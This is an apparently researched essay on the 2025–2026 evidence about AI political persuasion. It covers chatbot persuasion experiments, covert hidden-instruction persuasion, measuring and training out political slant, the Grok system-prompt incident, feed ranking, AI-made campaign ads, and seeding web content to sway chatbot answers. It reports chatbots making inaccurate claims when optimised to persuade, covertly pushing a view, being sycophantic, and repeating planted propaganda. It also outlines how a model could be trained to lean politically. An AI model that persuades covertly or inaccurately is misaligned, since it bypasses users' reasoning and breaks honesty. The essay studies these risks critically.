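The researchers then asked what makes a model more persuasive. If only the largest models persuaded well, the advantage would go to the few companies that can build them. The researchers compared model size with three other factors: post-training, the further training a model gets after it has learned to predict text; the prompt, or written instructions; and personalisation, which meant giving the model information such as the person's age, party and reasons for their opinion.

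| Change | Extra persuasion (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Ten times the computing power in training | 1.6 |
| A hundred times the computing power | 3.2 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o of about the same size | 3.5 |
| Post-training two downloadable models to pick persuasive replies | 2.3 |
| A prompt to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Personalisation | 0.4 |

Post-training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51%. In the method that worked, the researchers used 56,283 earlier conversations to train a second model to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. The chatbot drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest prediction. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1-8B, a small model that anyone can download, from about 6 points to about 9, the same level as a version of GPT-4o, which is a much larger model. Training models to imitate 9,000 successful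 conversations made no significant difference. The best prompt raised persuasiveness by 27%, from 8.3 points to 10.6.

The weak result for personalisation is surprising, since many warnings about AI and politics are about messages tailored to each voter. Personalisation never added as much as a point. But the models had only a short profile of each person. A chatbot that someone has talked to for a year about their marriage, debts and health would have far more information, and this study didn't test how persuasive such a chatbot could be.

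A small group can build a good persuader with a model that runs on a laptop, so the power to persuade is not limited to the largest AI companies. But the biggest gain in the table came from a change OpenAI made to its own product for reasons it did not publish. A company that controls the post-training of a popular chatbot could make it more persuasive without telling anyone, and might even do so by accident.

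Newer models appear to persuade better than professional campaign adverts. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models from 2025 on 19,145 people. On whether illegal immigrants should qualify for cheaper in-state college tuition, chatbots raised support by 20 percentage points and a campaign video by 13.5. On the minimum wage the figures were 13.6 and about 6, although the second comes from an earlier study because of a technical fault. An earlier experiment with Claude 3.5 had found no significant difference between AI and adverts. The comparison slightly favours the chatbots, because the adverts lasted 30 to 60 seconds while the typical conversation ran to seven turns.

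### Why facts persuade, and what happens to the truth

Hackenburg and colleagues gave the models eight strategies, including telling stories and appealing to the person's moral values. The most persuasive strategy was to supply a lot of facts and evidence. Appeals to moral values were less persuasive than a bare instruction to be as persuasive as possible. The researchers also counted 466,769 checkable claims in more than 91,000 conversations. Each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion between conditions.

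A likely explanation is that most people base a political opinion on a few reasons, and a chatbot can immediately answer each one with a statistic or an example, then offer another if they object. No human canvasser knows that much about 707 issues. The newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when prompted to use information, and fewer than ten otherwise.

This may not hold for every model. Chen and colleagues used the same information prompt and found that it made Claude and Grok more persuasive but GPT less so, with GPT-4.1's effect falling from 17.1 percentage points to 12.7. Facts and persuasion are strongly linked on average, but adding more facts does not always make a model more persuasive.

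Some changes that made chatbots more persuasive also made them less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues had a model with web search rate each claim, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81% of claims were accurate. For the newer GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate with the information prompt, compared with 78% with other prompts. The update that made GPT-4o 3.5 points more persuasive also cut its share of accurate claims by 12.5 percentage points.

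The researchers estimated that a chatbot combining the best model, prompt and training would move people by 15.9 points, or 26.5 if they had started out disagreeing. It would make about 22 claims per conversation. Nearly 30% of these, or six or seven, would be inaccurate, compared with about one inaccurate claim in the average conversation.

The inaccurate claims don't seem to be what persuades people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. When they trained models to imitate successful conversations, accuracy rose by almost five percentage points with no loss of persuasiveness. So the trade-off between accuracy and persuasiveness may come from the methods that have worked best so far, and a developer who cared could perhaps avoid it.

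Until someone does, it makes this kind of influence unfair in two ways. First, it is unfair to the listener. Giving people evidence normally respects their judgment, because they can examine it, but nobody can examine 22 claims in ten minutes. If a third of those claims are wrong, the chatbot is bypassing the person's reasoning while appearing to offer an argument. Second, it is unfair to political rivals. When a party makes a false claim in a television advert, its opponents can see it and reply, but they can't correct what a chatbot says in private because they never hear it.

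In *Language models are persuasive*, Stafford describes a pessimistic possibility in which each side looks for helpful facts, invents them where it has to, and finally tries to capture the institutions that produce them, so that its preferred "facts" get into the models. Stafford notes that this seems to happen already without AI, and doubts that facts will lose all their value. That seems right, but the scenario suggests that the fight over AI persuasion will partly be about who supplies the models with information.

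### When the same ability corrects false beliefs

The ability that lets a chatbot mislead people can also help them reason better. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that talking to an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, which many psychologists had thought evidence could hardly change. In *Just the Facts* (2026), the same three researchers ran two experiments with 2,193 Americans to find out why.

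Each person described a conspiracy theory they believed and gave their evidence for it. The AI summed up the theory in one statement, the person rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be true, and the two then discussed it. In the first experiment, the researchers removed or changed one element at a time. In the second, they used a newer model and added a control group.

| Experiment and condition | Average fall in belief (points out of 100) |
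|---|---|
| **First:** standard conversation | 10.9 |
| People knew the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| AI told to keep its replies short | 13.8 |
| AI told to avoid facts and reasoning | 3.8 |
| **Second:** standard conversation | 14.6 |
| One tailored message, no conversation | 11.8 |
| Conversation about something unrelated | 1.4 |

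Removing the facts was the only change that clearly weakened the effect. The AI still changed people's minds without a friendly tone, an appearance of neutrality or long replies, though the groups were too small to rule out modest differences between these conditions. People who distrusted AI also changed their minds, but somewhat less. In data from the 2024 study, people who said they were willing to revise their beliefs based on evidence changed their views more. These results fit the idea that people were responding to reasons.

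In the second experiment, average belief fell from about 80 to 66, so the typical participant still thought the theory more likely true than false. Of those who started on the "true" side of the scale, 23% ended on the "false" side, compared with 1.5% of the control group. The original results were larger than most that followed. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) cites a review that found an average effect of 0.45 standard deviations over nine trials, while the effects in the two original experiments were 0.79 and 1.15.

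People in these experiments ended up with better-supported beliefs by considering evidence about their own reasons, so the persuasion respected their autonomy on the definitions used so far. But the researchers chose which beliefs to target. Some conspiracies are real, and a chatbot with the opposite instructions would also present plenty of facts. The two conversations could feel much the same to the person having them. Telling people that the AI wanted to change their minds made no detectable difference here, which is reassuring when the AI is right but suggests that disclosure alone would be a weak defence when it is wrong.

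### From opinions to actions

People can state an opinion in a survey without acting on it, so a shift in opinion might have no political consequences. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could also change what people do. In two experiments with 14,779 people in the UK, chatbots tried to persuade participants to sign real petitions on subjects such as electoral reform, facial recognition and child poverty. Participants counted as having signed only if they went to a separate page, entered their name and email address, and agreed to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition.

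In the first experiment, from September 2025, a conversation raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points. People also gave that organisation about 8p more of their participation bonus, and were 11.3 percentage points more likely to leave a donation with it when offered the chance to switch charities. In the second, from March 2026, which used newer models and different strategies, the share who signed rose by 19.7 percentage points. The researchers found that these effects were as large as many from face-to-face canvassing, and often larger.

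The researchers found little relationship between how much a chatbot changed people's opinions and how many signatures it produced. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, the correlation was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and prompt in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways of changing their opinion but the worst of the eight at getting them to sign, though it still raised signing by 16.2 percentage points. A prompt that let the model mix all the strategies raised signing the most, by 23.7 points, followed by one that helped people make a specific plan to act.

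These correlations show that a ranking of chatbots by their effect on opinions can't be assumed to hold for behaviour. They compare conditions rather than individuals, so people whose opinions changed may still have been more likely to sign. With 8 or 15 conditions, the analysis could also miss a moderate relationship, particularly when all eight strategies had fairly similar effects on signing.

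The chatbot changed opinions mostly among people who did not already support the petition, but it increased signing mostly by getting existing supporters to act. Elections often depend on turnout, so a chatbot could affect a result without changing anybody's mind, and an experiment that measured only opinions would miss that effect. But signing a petition takes a minute or two, and these people did it in a paid survey straight after a chatbot had urged them to. Voting takes more effort and usually happens on another day.

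### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

None of this shows what would happen if a company quietly told its chatbot to push a political view on people who were using it for other things. Velez and colleagues built a chatbot service to find out. They recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota and gave them four weeks to get used to it. In August 2026, they randomly divided 3,160 of these voters into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group used a chatbot with a hidden instruction, and the other two used a normal one. At the end, each person in one of the normal-chatbot groups also had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued with them.

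The subject was universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone. The researchers chose it because few people have firm views on it and because it comes up naturally in talk about jobs, money or automation. When the subject was relevant, the chatbot was to add a sentence or two against the user's existing view, at most once per conversation.

| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
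|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Change in support for $1,500 a month, in percentage points | 1 | 21 |

The covert effect is so small that the researchers could only just distinguish it from zero. On the question about $1,500 a month, they could not, because the true figure may lie anywhere from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 3.7. The weekly surveys did not show the effect growing over time.

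Many people in the covert group never received the treatment. After five weeks, only a third of the group had had a conversation in which basic income came up. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. That raised the share to 60% by the end, but the chatbot still mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

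If the hidden instruction affected only those who encountered the subject, the average effect equals the share exposed multiplied by the effect on each of them:

0.034 = 0.60 × effect per exposed person

effect per exposed person = 0.034 ÷ 0.60 ≈ 0.057

Velez and colleagues use a stricter measure of exposure, which counts only conversations where the chatbot argued its assigned side. Among people who completed the final survey, the hidden instruction raised the share with such conversations by 51 percentage points. Dividing the overall effect by that increase gives an effect of 0.068 per person reached. By either measure, the effect per person reached is less than a fifth of the 0.36 from one open conversation. The tenfold gap therefore arose partly because the chatbot missed about half of the people, which accounts for a factor of about two, and partly because it had less effect on those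 it reached, which accounts for a factor of about five.

The models could persuade people when they argued openly. In a separate test before the experiment, one open conversation about basic income moved people by 0.56 standard deviations with one of the two models and 0.82 with the other. The covert version lacked people's attention, because a user who wants help with a budget reads past a sentence on welfare policy. Its remarks on basic income came to a median of 54 words in a conversation about something else, compared with 212 in the open one.

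The main limit on persuasion was that very few people ever spent several minutes thinking about the subject with the chatbot. Reaching more people with the same passing remarks would have achieved little. Users whose habits gave the chatbot more openings had more than twice as many conversations in which it tried to persuade them as those with the fewest, but they were no more persuaded.

The researchers also argue that covert persuasion has a commercial cost. People whose chatbot had the hidden instruction were slightly more likely to say that it seemed biased or was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. But these differences were only about 0.12 standard deviations, and over the eight weeks these people used the chatbot about as much as people with a normal one and trusted it no less. Participants also knew from the start that they might encounter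 persuasion. A company with many competitors might worry about such a cost, but one with few competitors, or with an owner who cared more about politics than profit, might accept it.

### What could bring more people within reach

Tappin (2025), in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, argues that the most popular content reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, whereas persuasiveness rarely varies nearly that much between messages. If a campaign got 10,000 people to sit through an open conversation and won over 21% of them, it would gain 2,100 supporters. A company that shifted 1% of 10 million users would gain 100,000. The 1% figure is uncertain, because the field experiment could not rule out zero, but even a weak effect matters when the audience is very large, and only a few companies have audiences of that size.

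In *Weaponising AI for political persuasion*, Olejnik expects AI to have "unprecedented influence over human beliefs" soon, and cites experiments on the 2024 American presidential race and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. Simon, in *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy*, thinks that AI is nowhere near deciding elections and that a slow loss of trust in institutions is the greater danger. Simon's view is better supported for now, because Olejnik's evidence only covers people who are already talking to a chatbot, but several things could change that.

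People may start to talk to chatbots about politics more. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, an analysis in the newsletter Free Systems, found that politics made up about half a percent of American conversations with Claude in April and May 2026, about the same as home furnishing. At that rate, someone who has ten conversations a week would have a political one about every five months. The share rose by about 20% in states that held primaries in May. Only 3% of the political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation. In late September, according to Anthropic figures cited by Velez and colleagues, elections and voting made up 0.51% of conversations, and requests for advice on how to vote made up about 0.01%.

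Those rare conversations may matter more than most. When users bring up an election themselves, the chatbot has their attention, which the covert persuader lacked. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote in the midterms* (2026) describes a man in West Virginia who spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT. Velez and colleagues expect such users to be hard to influence, because people who raise politics tend to be engaged and to have settled views. That makes sense for a presidential race, but voters also told NPR that they use chatbots for minor contests with little news coverage, where even an engaged voter may know almost nothing about the candidates.

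A chatbot could have more or less influence on a voter's choice of candidate than on their view of a policy. In a high-profile race, party loyalty and many competing messages leave a chatbot little chance to change votes. In a county council election, its summary might be the only thing a voter reads, and leaving out one candidate's best argument could be enough to change that person's vote. The field experiment covered neither kind of election.

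Companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support, could have more influence than the assistant used in the field experiment. Their users talk to them often, including about personal subjects with a political side, such as rent, childcare or a sick parent. In the experiment, the views of people who had trusted the chatbot beforehand seemed to shift more than those of people who hadn't (0.060 standard deviations against 0.021), but that difference could easily be chance. Few participants can have felt the attachment that some people have to a companion after only four weeks with a new assistant, so the experiment provides little evidence about how persuasive companions could be.

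Finally, a company could make its chatbot lean left or right on every issue instead of pushing a view on just one. Immigration came up in 0.3% of conversations in the field experiment and abortion in 0.04%, so a chatbot pushing a view on either would have had very few chances to persuade. A chatbot with a general lean could use every political conversation. Its effect on any single opinion might remain tiny, but the effects could add up if they all favoured the same party. Velez and colleagues point out that outsiders would find a general lean easier to detect, since the bias would appear in answers to many different questions. But they would have to be looking for it, and it would be harder to recognise as an attempt at persuasion than Grok's behaviour in May 2025, when it brought up South African politics in conversations about baseball.

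## Slanted answers, ranked feeds and fabricated content

*What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) describes research by the political scientist Jonathan Nagler, who found that people asking chatbots about politics wanted facts, such as the date of an election, much more often than judgments, such as whom to vote for. Between 5% and 18% of the queries in his samples from Grok and ChatGPT were political, many times the share found on Claude. A chatbot can influence these people without arguing, through what it mentions and how it words it. A social media company can influence them by choosing which posts they see, and a campaign can show them events that never happened. These methods don't require several minutes of a person's attention, which the covert chatbot in the eight-week experiment failed to get.

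### Measuring slant

A chatbot can write that a policy is "popular but expensive" or "expensive but popular". Both may be accurate, and neither would prove bias. But if the chatbot always ends on the drawback for one party's policies and on the benefit for the other's, it steadily pushes users in one direction. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) calls this covert political bias and measures it by comparing a model's answers to matching requests.

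They chose 50 pairs of subjects with similar roles on the left and right of American politics, such as socialism and capitalism, or Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan. They asked each model, in the same words, to make the case for and against both subjects in a pair. Another language model then judged the answers in two ways. For "sentiment consistency", it compared the two answers and looked for 38 techniques, such as leaving out unhelpful evidence or presenting one side's most extreme members as typical. For "helpfulness consistency", it rated each answer separately on how directly it did what the user had asked.

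A model has to do well on both. If it hedges everything, it treats the two sides alike but helps no one. It could also help every user equally by writing propaganda for whichever side they name, but then it would manipulate them all.

In one example, GPT-5.5 was asked to criticise Christianity and listed ten harms, from abuse cover-ups to authoritarian politics. Given the same request about Islam, it declined to make a "blanket attack", criticised particular laws and movements, and stressed how varied Muslims are. Someone who saw only one of these answers might find it reasonable.

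| Model | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.2% | 78.8% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% |
| Qwen3-14B, before consistency training | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B, after consistency training | 61.5% | 95.1% |

Two versions of Grok came first and last among the leading models in this table, so political even-handedness can vary a lot between versions of the same company's model.

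These percentages measure unevenness, not a consistent lean. The judge scored how far two answers diverged, so a model that favoured the left on guns and the right on taxes could score as badly as one that always favoured the left. The evidence for a consistent lean comes from other research that Phan and colleagues cite, most of which found left-of-centre answers.

Choosing the pairs is also a political judgment. Some people would deny that Islam and Christianity play equivalent roles in a country where Muslims are a small minority. When one side of a dispute has much better evidence, treating both sides identically would mislead the user. Phan and colleagues say their method targets only contested framing, not consensus positions, but people also disagree about where consensus ends.

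### Training a model to be even-handed

Phan and colleagues then tried to remove the bias from Qwen3-14B, a small model that anyone can download. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers, gets a score for each, and gradually produces more of the kind that score well. For about 500 training prompts, they had Gemini 3.1 Pro write a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer on each topic as reference points. Gemini then placed each of Qwen's answers on a scale from 1 (left) to 5 (right) and rated how helpful it was. In simplified form, the score was:

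reward = balance × helpfulness

Balance is highest at 3, the midpoint. The two parts are multiplied, so a perfectly balanced answer that avoids the question earns very little. On about 500 other prompts, the reward depended only on helpfulness.

The trained model did better on both measures than every leading model in the comparison. GPT-5.5 was the judge, so the model wasn't marked by its own trainer. On a separate test of even-handedness, the trained model's score rose from 82% to 98%. Written instructions were less effective. When the researchers gave Claude models an instruction Anthropic had published to make them even-handed, the models' answers became more balanced but less helpful, with almost no overall gain.

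The researchers tested single answers, mostly about American politics, so they could have missed a slant that emerges over a long conversation. They also didn't test whether people who use the trained model end up with less skewed opinions. Phan and colleagues point out that the midpoint on an issue is not necessarily what the public would agree on, and suggest developers might instead aim for the views of a citizens' assembly.

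The method would work just as well for a company that wanted a biased chatbot. If the company gave the highest reward to answers at 2 instead of 3, it could use only about a thousand prompts to train a model to lean slightly left on everything. David Rozado had already shown that a little extra training can move a model to almost any position on the political spectrum.

There is some evidence that an unintended lean can affect voters. In a 2024 study of 935 American voters, Yujin Potter and colleagues found that about 20% of Donald Trump's supporters said they supported him less after brief conversations with language models. The researchers had found that such models tended to favour Joe Biden.

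### One edit to Grok

Grok's behaviour in May 2025 shows how easy it can be to put a political claim in a chatbot's answers. Grok is made by Elon Musk's company xAI, and users of his social network X can ask it questions by tagging it in a post. On 14 May, people who had asked about baseball salaries or television got replies about "white genocide" in South Africa, the claim that a campaign exists to exterminate white people there. A South African court had dismissed the idea as imaginary three months earlier. Musk, who grew up in South Africa, had repeatedly accused its government of persecuting white people.

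According to xAI, someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives with every user's message. The change told Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. xAI said this broke its rules and the person had bypassed its review process, but it did not name the person. It promised to publish the system prompts, tighten the review of changes and have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

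The new text affected conversations across X within hours, without any retraining of the model. Users noticed quickly because the replies were absurdly off topic. If the instruction had applied only to questions about South Africa, they might have assumed that Grok normally answered that way. The episode is therefore poor evidence that outsiders would catch a more careful attempt.

Publishing the prompts was an improvement. When Grok praised Hitler in July 2025, outsiders could see that xAI had recently told it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. But a published prompt can't reveal a slant that comes from training, and readers have to trust that the company is using the prompt it published.

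### Fact-checkers with a political side

Social media companies have cut back on human fact-checkers, and many people on X now ask Grok whether a post is true. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) tested what happens when a chatbot in that role has a political slant. The study used two versions of a GPT-5.1 chatbot. The left-wing version could search only left-leaning news outlets and was instructed to reflect left-leaning principles. The right-wing version was set up the same way with right-leaning outlets and principles. Both also had to cite fact-checking organisations such as Snopes where possible.

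Across two studies, 705 Americans rated their trust in eight political headlines on a five-point scale, discussed each headline with a chatbot, and rated their trust again. In the first study everyone used both versions of the chatbot, and in the second each person chose one.

| Chatbot's verdict | Average change in trust, first study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| True headline called true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
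| True headline called false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False headline called false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False headline called true | +0.45 | +0.27 |

When the chatbot wrongly called a true headline false, trust in the headline fell by about as much as it rose when the chatbot correctly called it true. People resisted more when the chatbot called a false headline true, but still moved towards its answer. Whether the chatbot's political leaning matched their own made surprisingly little difference. The main exception in the first study was that people gained less trust in a true headline that didn't suit their side when they also saw the chatbot as politically distant.

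Most of these changes were improvements, because both versions were usually right. The left-wing version correctly identified 88% to 91% of true headlines and the right-wing version 80% to 86%. So the experiment shows that people tend to accept a verdict even from a chatbot with visibly partisan sources. It is weaker evidence about the effect of slanted wording. The experiment also had no group that rated the headlines twice without a chatbot, so some of the change may come from people giving the answer they thought the researchers expected.

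When people could choose, 89% of liberals picked the left-wing version and 64% of conservatives the right-wing one. This suggests that a market with many chatbots could split along partisan lines, much as cable news did. That would limit any single company's influence over the public but leave most people with a fact-checker whose mistakes favor their own side.

### When is influence fair?

A useful chatbot ought to change some opinions, but it is hard to say which changes are acceptable without first deciding which opinions are right. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes a comparison with deliberative polling, a method the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. The organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing material, and have them discuss the issues in small groups and question experts who disagree.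 They then repeat the survey. The change in average opinion is an estimate of how the public's views would change if people had good information and time to think.

Hewitt and colleagues took 65 proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023, ranging from ranked-choice voting to a monthly payment of $1,000 for every adult. They randomly assigned 4,088 people in the US to one of six language models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4. About three-quarters discussed the proposals with their assigned model, and the rest discussed travel. The researchers set the models up as discussion partners and didn't tell them to persuade anyone.

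This gave two numbers for each proposal, the average shift in the original poll and the average shift after talking to a model. If chatbots influence people the way deliberation does, proposals that gained support in the polls should also tend to gain support after the conversations. They did, and chance alone would rarely produce so strong a pattern (p = 0.02 for the political proposals and 0.01 for proposals about chatbots). The travel group showed no such pattern.

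Talking to a chatbot, however, left the average gap between Democrats and Republicans about the same, while deliberation narrowed it by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Individual opinions became slightly more spread out after the chatbot conversations, though the increase wasn't clearly larger than in the travel group. Hewitt and colleagues suspect sycophancy, since a stranger with different politics will often push back where a chatbot agrees, but the study didn't test this explanation.

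The six models had very similar effects, which suggests that no one company is already pushing its users in an unusual direction. But the similarity also gives less reason to rely on competition, because chatbots that all lean the same way don't offset each other's influence.

Deliberation is an attractive standard because people who disagree about carbon taxes might still agree on a fair way to discuss them. But the benchmark compares only the results of the two processes, so a chatbot that invented statistics would pass if it moved people to the same average opinion as an honest discussion. This gap is serious because some methods that make chatbots more persuasive also make them less accurate.

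The standard also depends on who picks the experts and writes the briefing material. More than half of the 65 proposals came from a forum on AI chatbots that carried Meta's name, and Meta makes a chatbot. Polls also go out of date, which is why Hewitt and colleagues left out immigration. A chatbot's answer might even draw on important information that the citizens in a poll never heard, in which case disagreeing with the poll would be a strength.

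Hewitt and colleagues accept most of these limits and advise against training models to match the polls. The comparison is more useful as a warning sign. For example, they suggest paying special attention when a model moves people away from the deliberative result and the model's maker benefits.

### Choosing what people see

A social media company can influence opinion even if every post in its feed is true and written by someone else. Until recently, the best experiments suggested ranking posts had little political effect. Around the 2020 US election, Andrew Guess and colleagues worked with Meta to switch thousands of Facebook and Instagram users from the usual ranked feed to one showing the newest posts first. After three months, these users had spent less time on the platforms and seen quite different posts, but the researchers found no significant change in their political attitudes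 or in polarisation.

An experiment on X suggests why. Germain Gauthier and colleagues, who published the results in *Nature* in 2026, randomly assigned almost 5,000 American users to the ranked feed or the newest-first feed for seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had previously used the newest-first feed, switching to the ranked one moved some political opinions to the right. These users were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans emphasise, such as immigration and crime, and 7.4 points less likely to have a favourable view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Switching the ranked feed off had no comparable effect.

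The researchers' explanation is that the ranked feed showed more posts from conservative activists and fewer from traditional news organisations. Users began to follow some of these activists and kept seeing their posts after the ranking was switched off. If so, the Meta experiment came too late to detect this kind of influence, because its participants had used a ranked feed for years. It would also mean that a right to switch off ranking, a popular proposal for regulation, may do little for existing users.

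The experiment did not change which party people identified with or how they felt about the other side. It measured X's algorithm as it was in 2023. X has since rebuilt its ranking system around technology from Grok, so the direction and size of the effect could have changed.

Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2025 that they had tested feed ranking on X without the company's cooperation. During the 2024 presidential campaign, 1,256 users installed a browser extension that reordered their feeds for ten days. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices, and the extension moved these posts up for some people and down for others. On a scale from 0 to 100, feelings towards the other party became about two points warmer among those who saw fewer such posts and about two points colder among those who saw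 more. The researchers compare the size of these shifts to roughly three years of change in the US population.

Two points is a small change, and ten days isn't long enough to show whether it lasts. But the effect came from moving only certain posts in an otherwise unchanged feed, and it worked in both directions. A company could use the same tool to make its users calmer or angrier, and the users couldn't easily tell which it was doing.

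This can happen even if no one at a company has political motives. Smitha Milli and colleagues compared ranked and newest-first feeds on Twitter (now X) in early 2023. Of the political posts chosen by the ranking, 62% expressed anger, compared with 52% in the newest-first feed. Users did not prefer the political posts the ranking picked for them.

### Fabrication in the 2026 midterms

The American midterm elections of November 2026 were the first in which campaigns spent heavily on advertisements made with AI. In one fabricated scene described by PolitiFact, a realistic AI-generated version of James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, declares that "Jesus Christ was a radical feminist" as a woman hurries children past him. The group Citizens for Sanity posted six advertisements within a few days that used AI-generated content to mock him.

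The Wesleyan Media Project, a group of academics who track political advertising, kept a running count. They looked for disclaimers and news reports, and examined suspicious images themselves.

| Date of count | AI advertisements found | Estimated spending |
|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | 33 | about $20 million |
| Early September | 164 | just under $80 million |
| Mid-October | 220 | $137 million |

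The first two rows come from the Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026). The October spending figure comes from the project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026), and the number of advertisements comes from Greenwood's *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (2026). After the election, Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026) put the total at $187 million, more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure, which implies that campaigns spent less than about $62,000 on such advertisements in the whole 2024 cycle.

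These sums are still a small part of political advertising. In two weeks from late September, advertisers spent $463 million on Senate races, over three times what the researchers had found for AI advertisements up to mid-October. The true figure for AI is certainly higher. Michael Franz, one of the project's directors, explained in the Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* that the team could spot an obvious fake, such as Barack Obama patting a Republican candidate on the back as he holds a pile of cash, but would miss subtler uses. Federal law doesn't require a label, nor do many states, and 69% of the AI advertisements in the September count had none.

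Republican candidates and groups supporting them paid for 80% of the advertisements in that count, and Democrats and their supporters paid for 11%. According to Deck, the Republican share was 90% by the end. The technology is cheap and available to everyone, so this gap must come from what campaigns were willing to do and how much they spent showing the results.

The NPR report *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) followed an election in which Republicans suffered heavy losses. Talarico won, although he had been one of the most deepfaked candidates in the country. These results make it hard to argue that fabricated ads decide elections, but they don't show that the ads had no effect. Republicans might have lost by more without them, and there is no comparable election without the ads to test this. *Human-Made Ads Still Perform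 Better Than AI Spots, Study Finds* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that consumers tend to prefer ads made by people. This might limit the appeal of AI ads, but preferring an ad is different from voting for a candidate. Republican strategists told NPR that campaigns were still learning how to use the technology.

### Chatbots as sources and as targets

AI companies have more direct control over what their own chatbots do at election time. Mark Krass of the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute in New York, tested six of them, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. He asked them about election conspiracy theories, had them try to identify deepfakes, and requested deceptive images, such as a dumpster full of ballots. Bode and Groome describe the chatbots' rejection of conspiracy theories as promising. That is probably the easiest of the three tasks, since fact-checkers have already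 written about the well-known theories but not about a deepfake posted an hour ago. Refusing to make a false image also gives only limited protection while people can make the same image with software they run themselves.

Princeton researcher Kevin Greene checked what chatbots told people about when, where and how to vote, and who was eligible. Most answers were about 92% to 95% accurate, but accuracy was consistently lower in Spanish than in English or Chinese. An error rate of 5% to 8% is high here, because someone who goes to the wrong polling place may lose their vote. If Spanish speakers get more wrong answers, the errors could also affect their turnout more than other groups', without anyone intending it.

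As more people get their information from chatbots, some campaigns have begun trying to influence chatbots' answers about candidates. A chatbot that searches the web bases its answers on the pages it finds, so a campaign can publish many pages designed to be found and quoted. This may be no worse than ordinary publicity if the pages are accurate and signed by the campaign. It becomes deceptive when the campaign publishes them on sites made to look like independent news outlets, because the user then gets an advertisement presented as a neutral assistant's answer.

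The best-studied attempt is the Pravda network, a foreign group of pro-Russian websites. It publishes millions of articles but has few human readers, so researchers suspect that its articles are meant for software. In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. Maxim Alyukov and colleagues later found a rate of only about 5%, mainly on obscure questions that reliable sources had not covered. If they are right, the risk is greatest in minor local elections, where a candidate's opponents may have written most of what is online about the candidate.

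Governments also use chatbots to produce propaganda. In August 2024, OpenAI closed a group of ChatGPT accounts that an Iranian operation had used to write articles and comments about the US election, posing as both progressives and conservatives. Most of the social media posts that OpenAI identified got few or no likes, shares or comments. OpenAI has continued to report such operations, including one in October 2026. These reports are incomplete because a company can find only the operations that use its own models, and the most competent operations are the least likely to get caught.

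### What if people ignore it?

The main objection to this concern is that most people pay little attention to political content and discount much of what they do see. Good evidence supports this. In a Pew Research Center survey, only 8% of American adults said they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. In 2018, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman reviewed 49 field experiments on campaigning and concluded that advertising and contact from campaigns have, on average, no effect on how people vote in general elections. The midterms seem to fit this pattern, as does the tiny effect of eight weeks of covert persuasion.

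The objection is strongest against the idea that AI could make large numbers of people switch parties. It is weaker against agenda setting, which means influencing which issues people consider when they judge politicians. A voter who already trusts Republicans on crime and Democrats on health care may vote differently depending on which subject has filled their feed that month, without changing their mind about either party. The X experiment found this kind of change in what people considered important, but no change in party loyalty.

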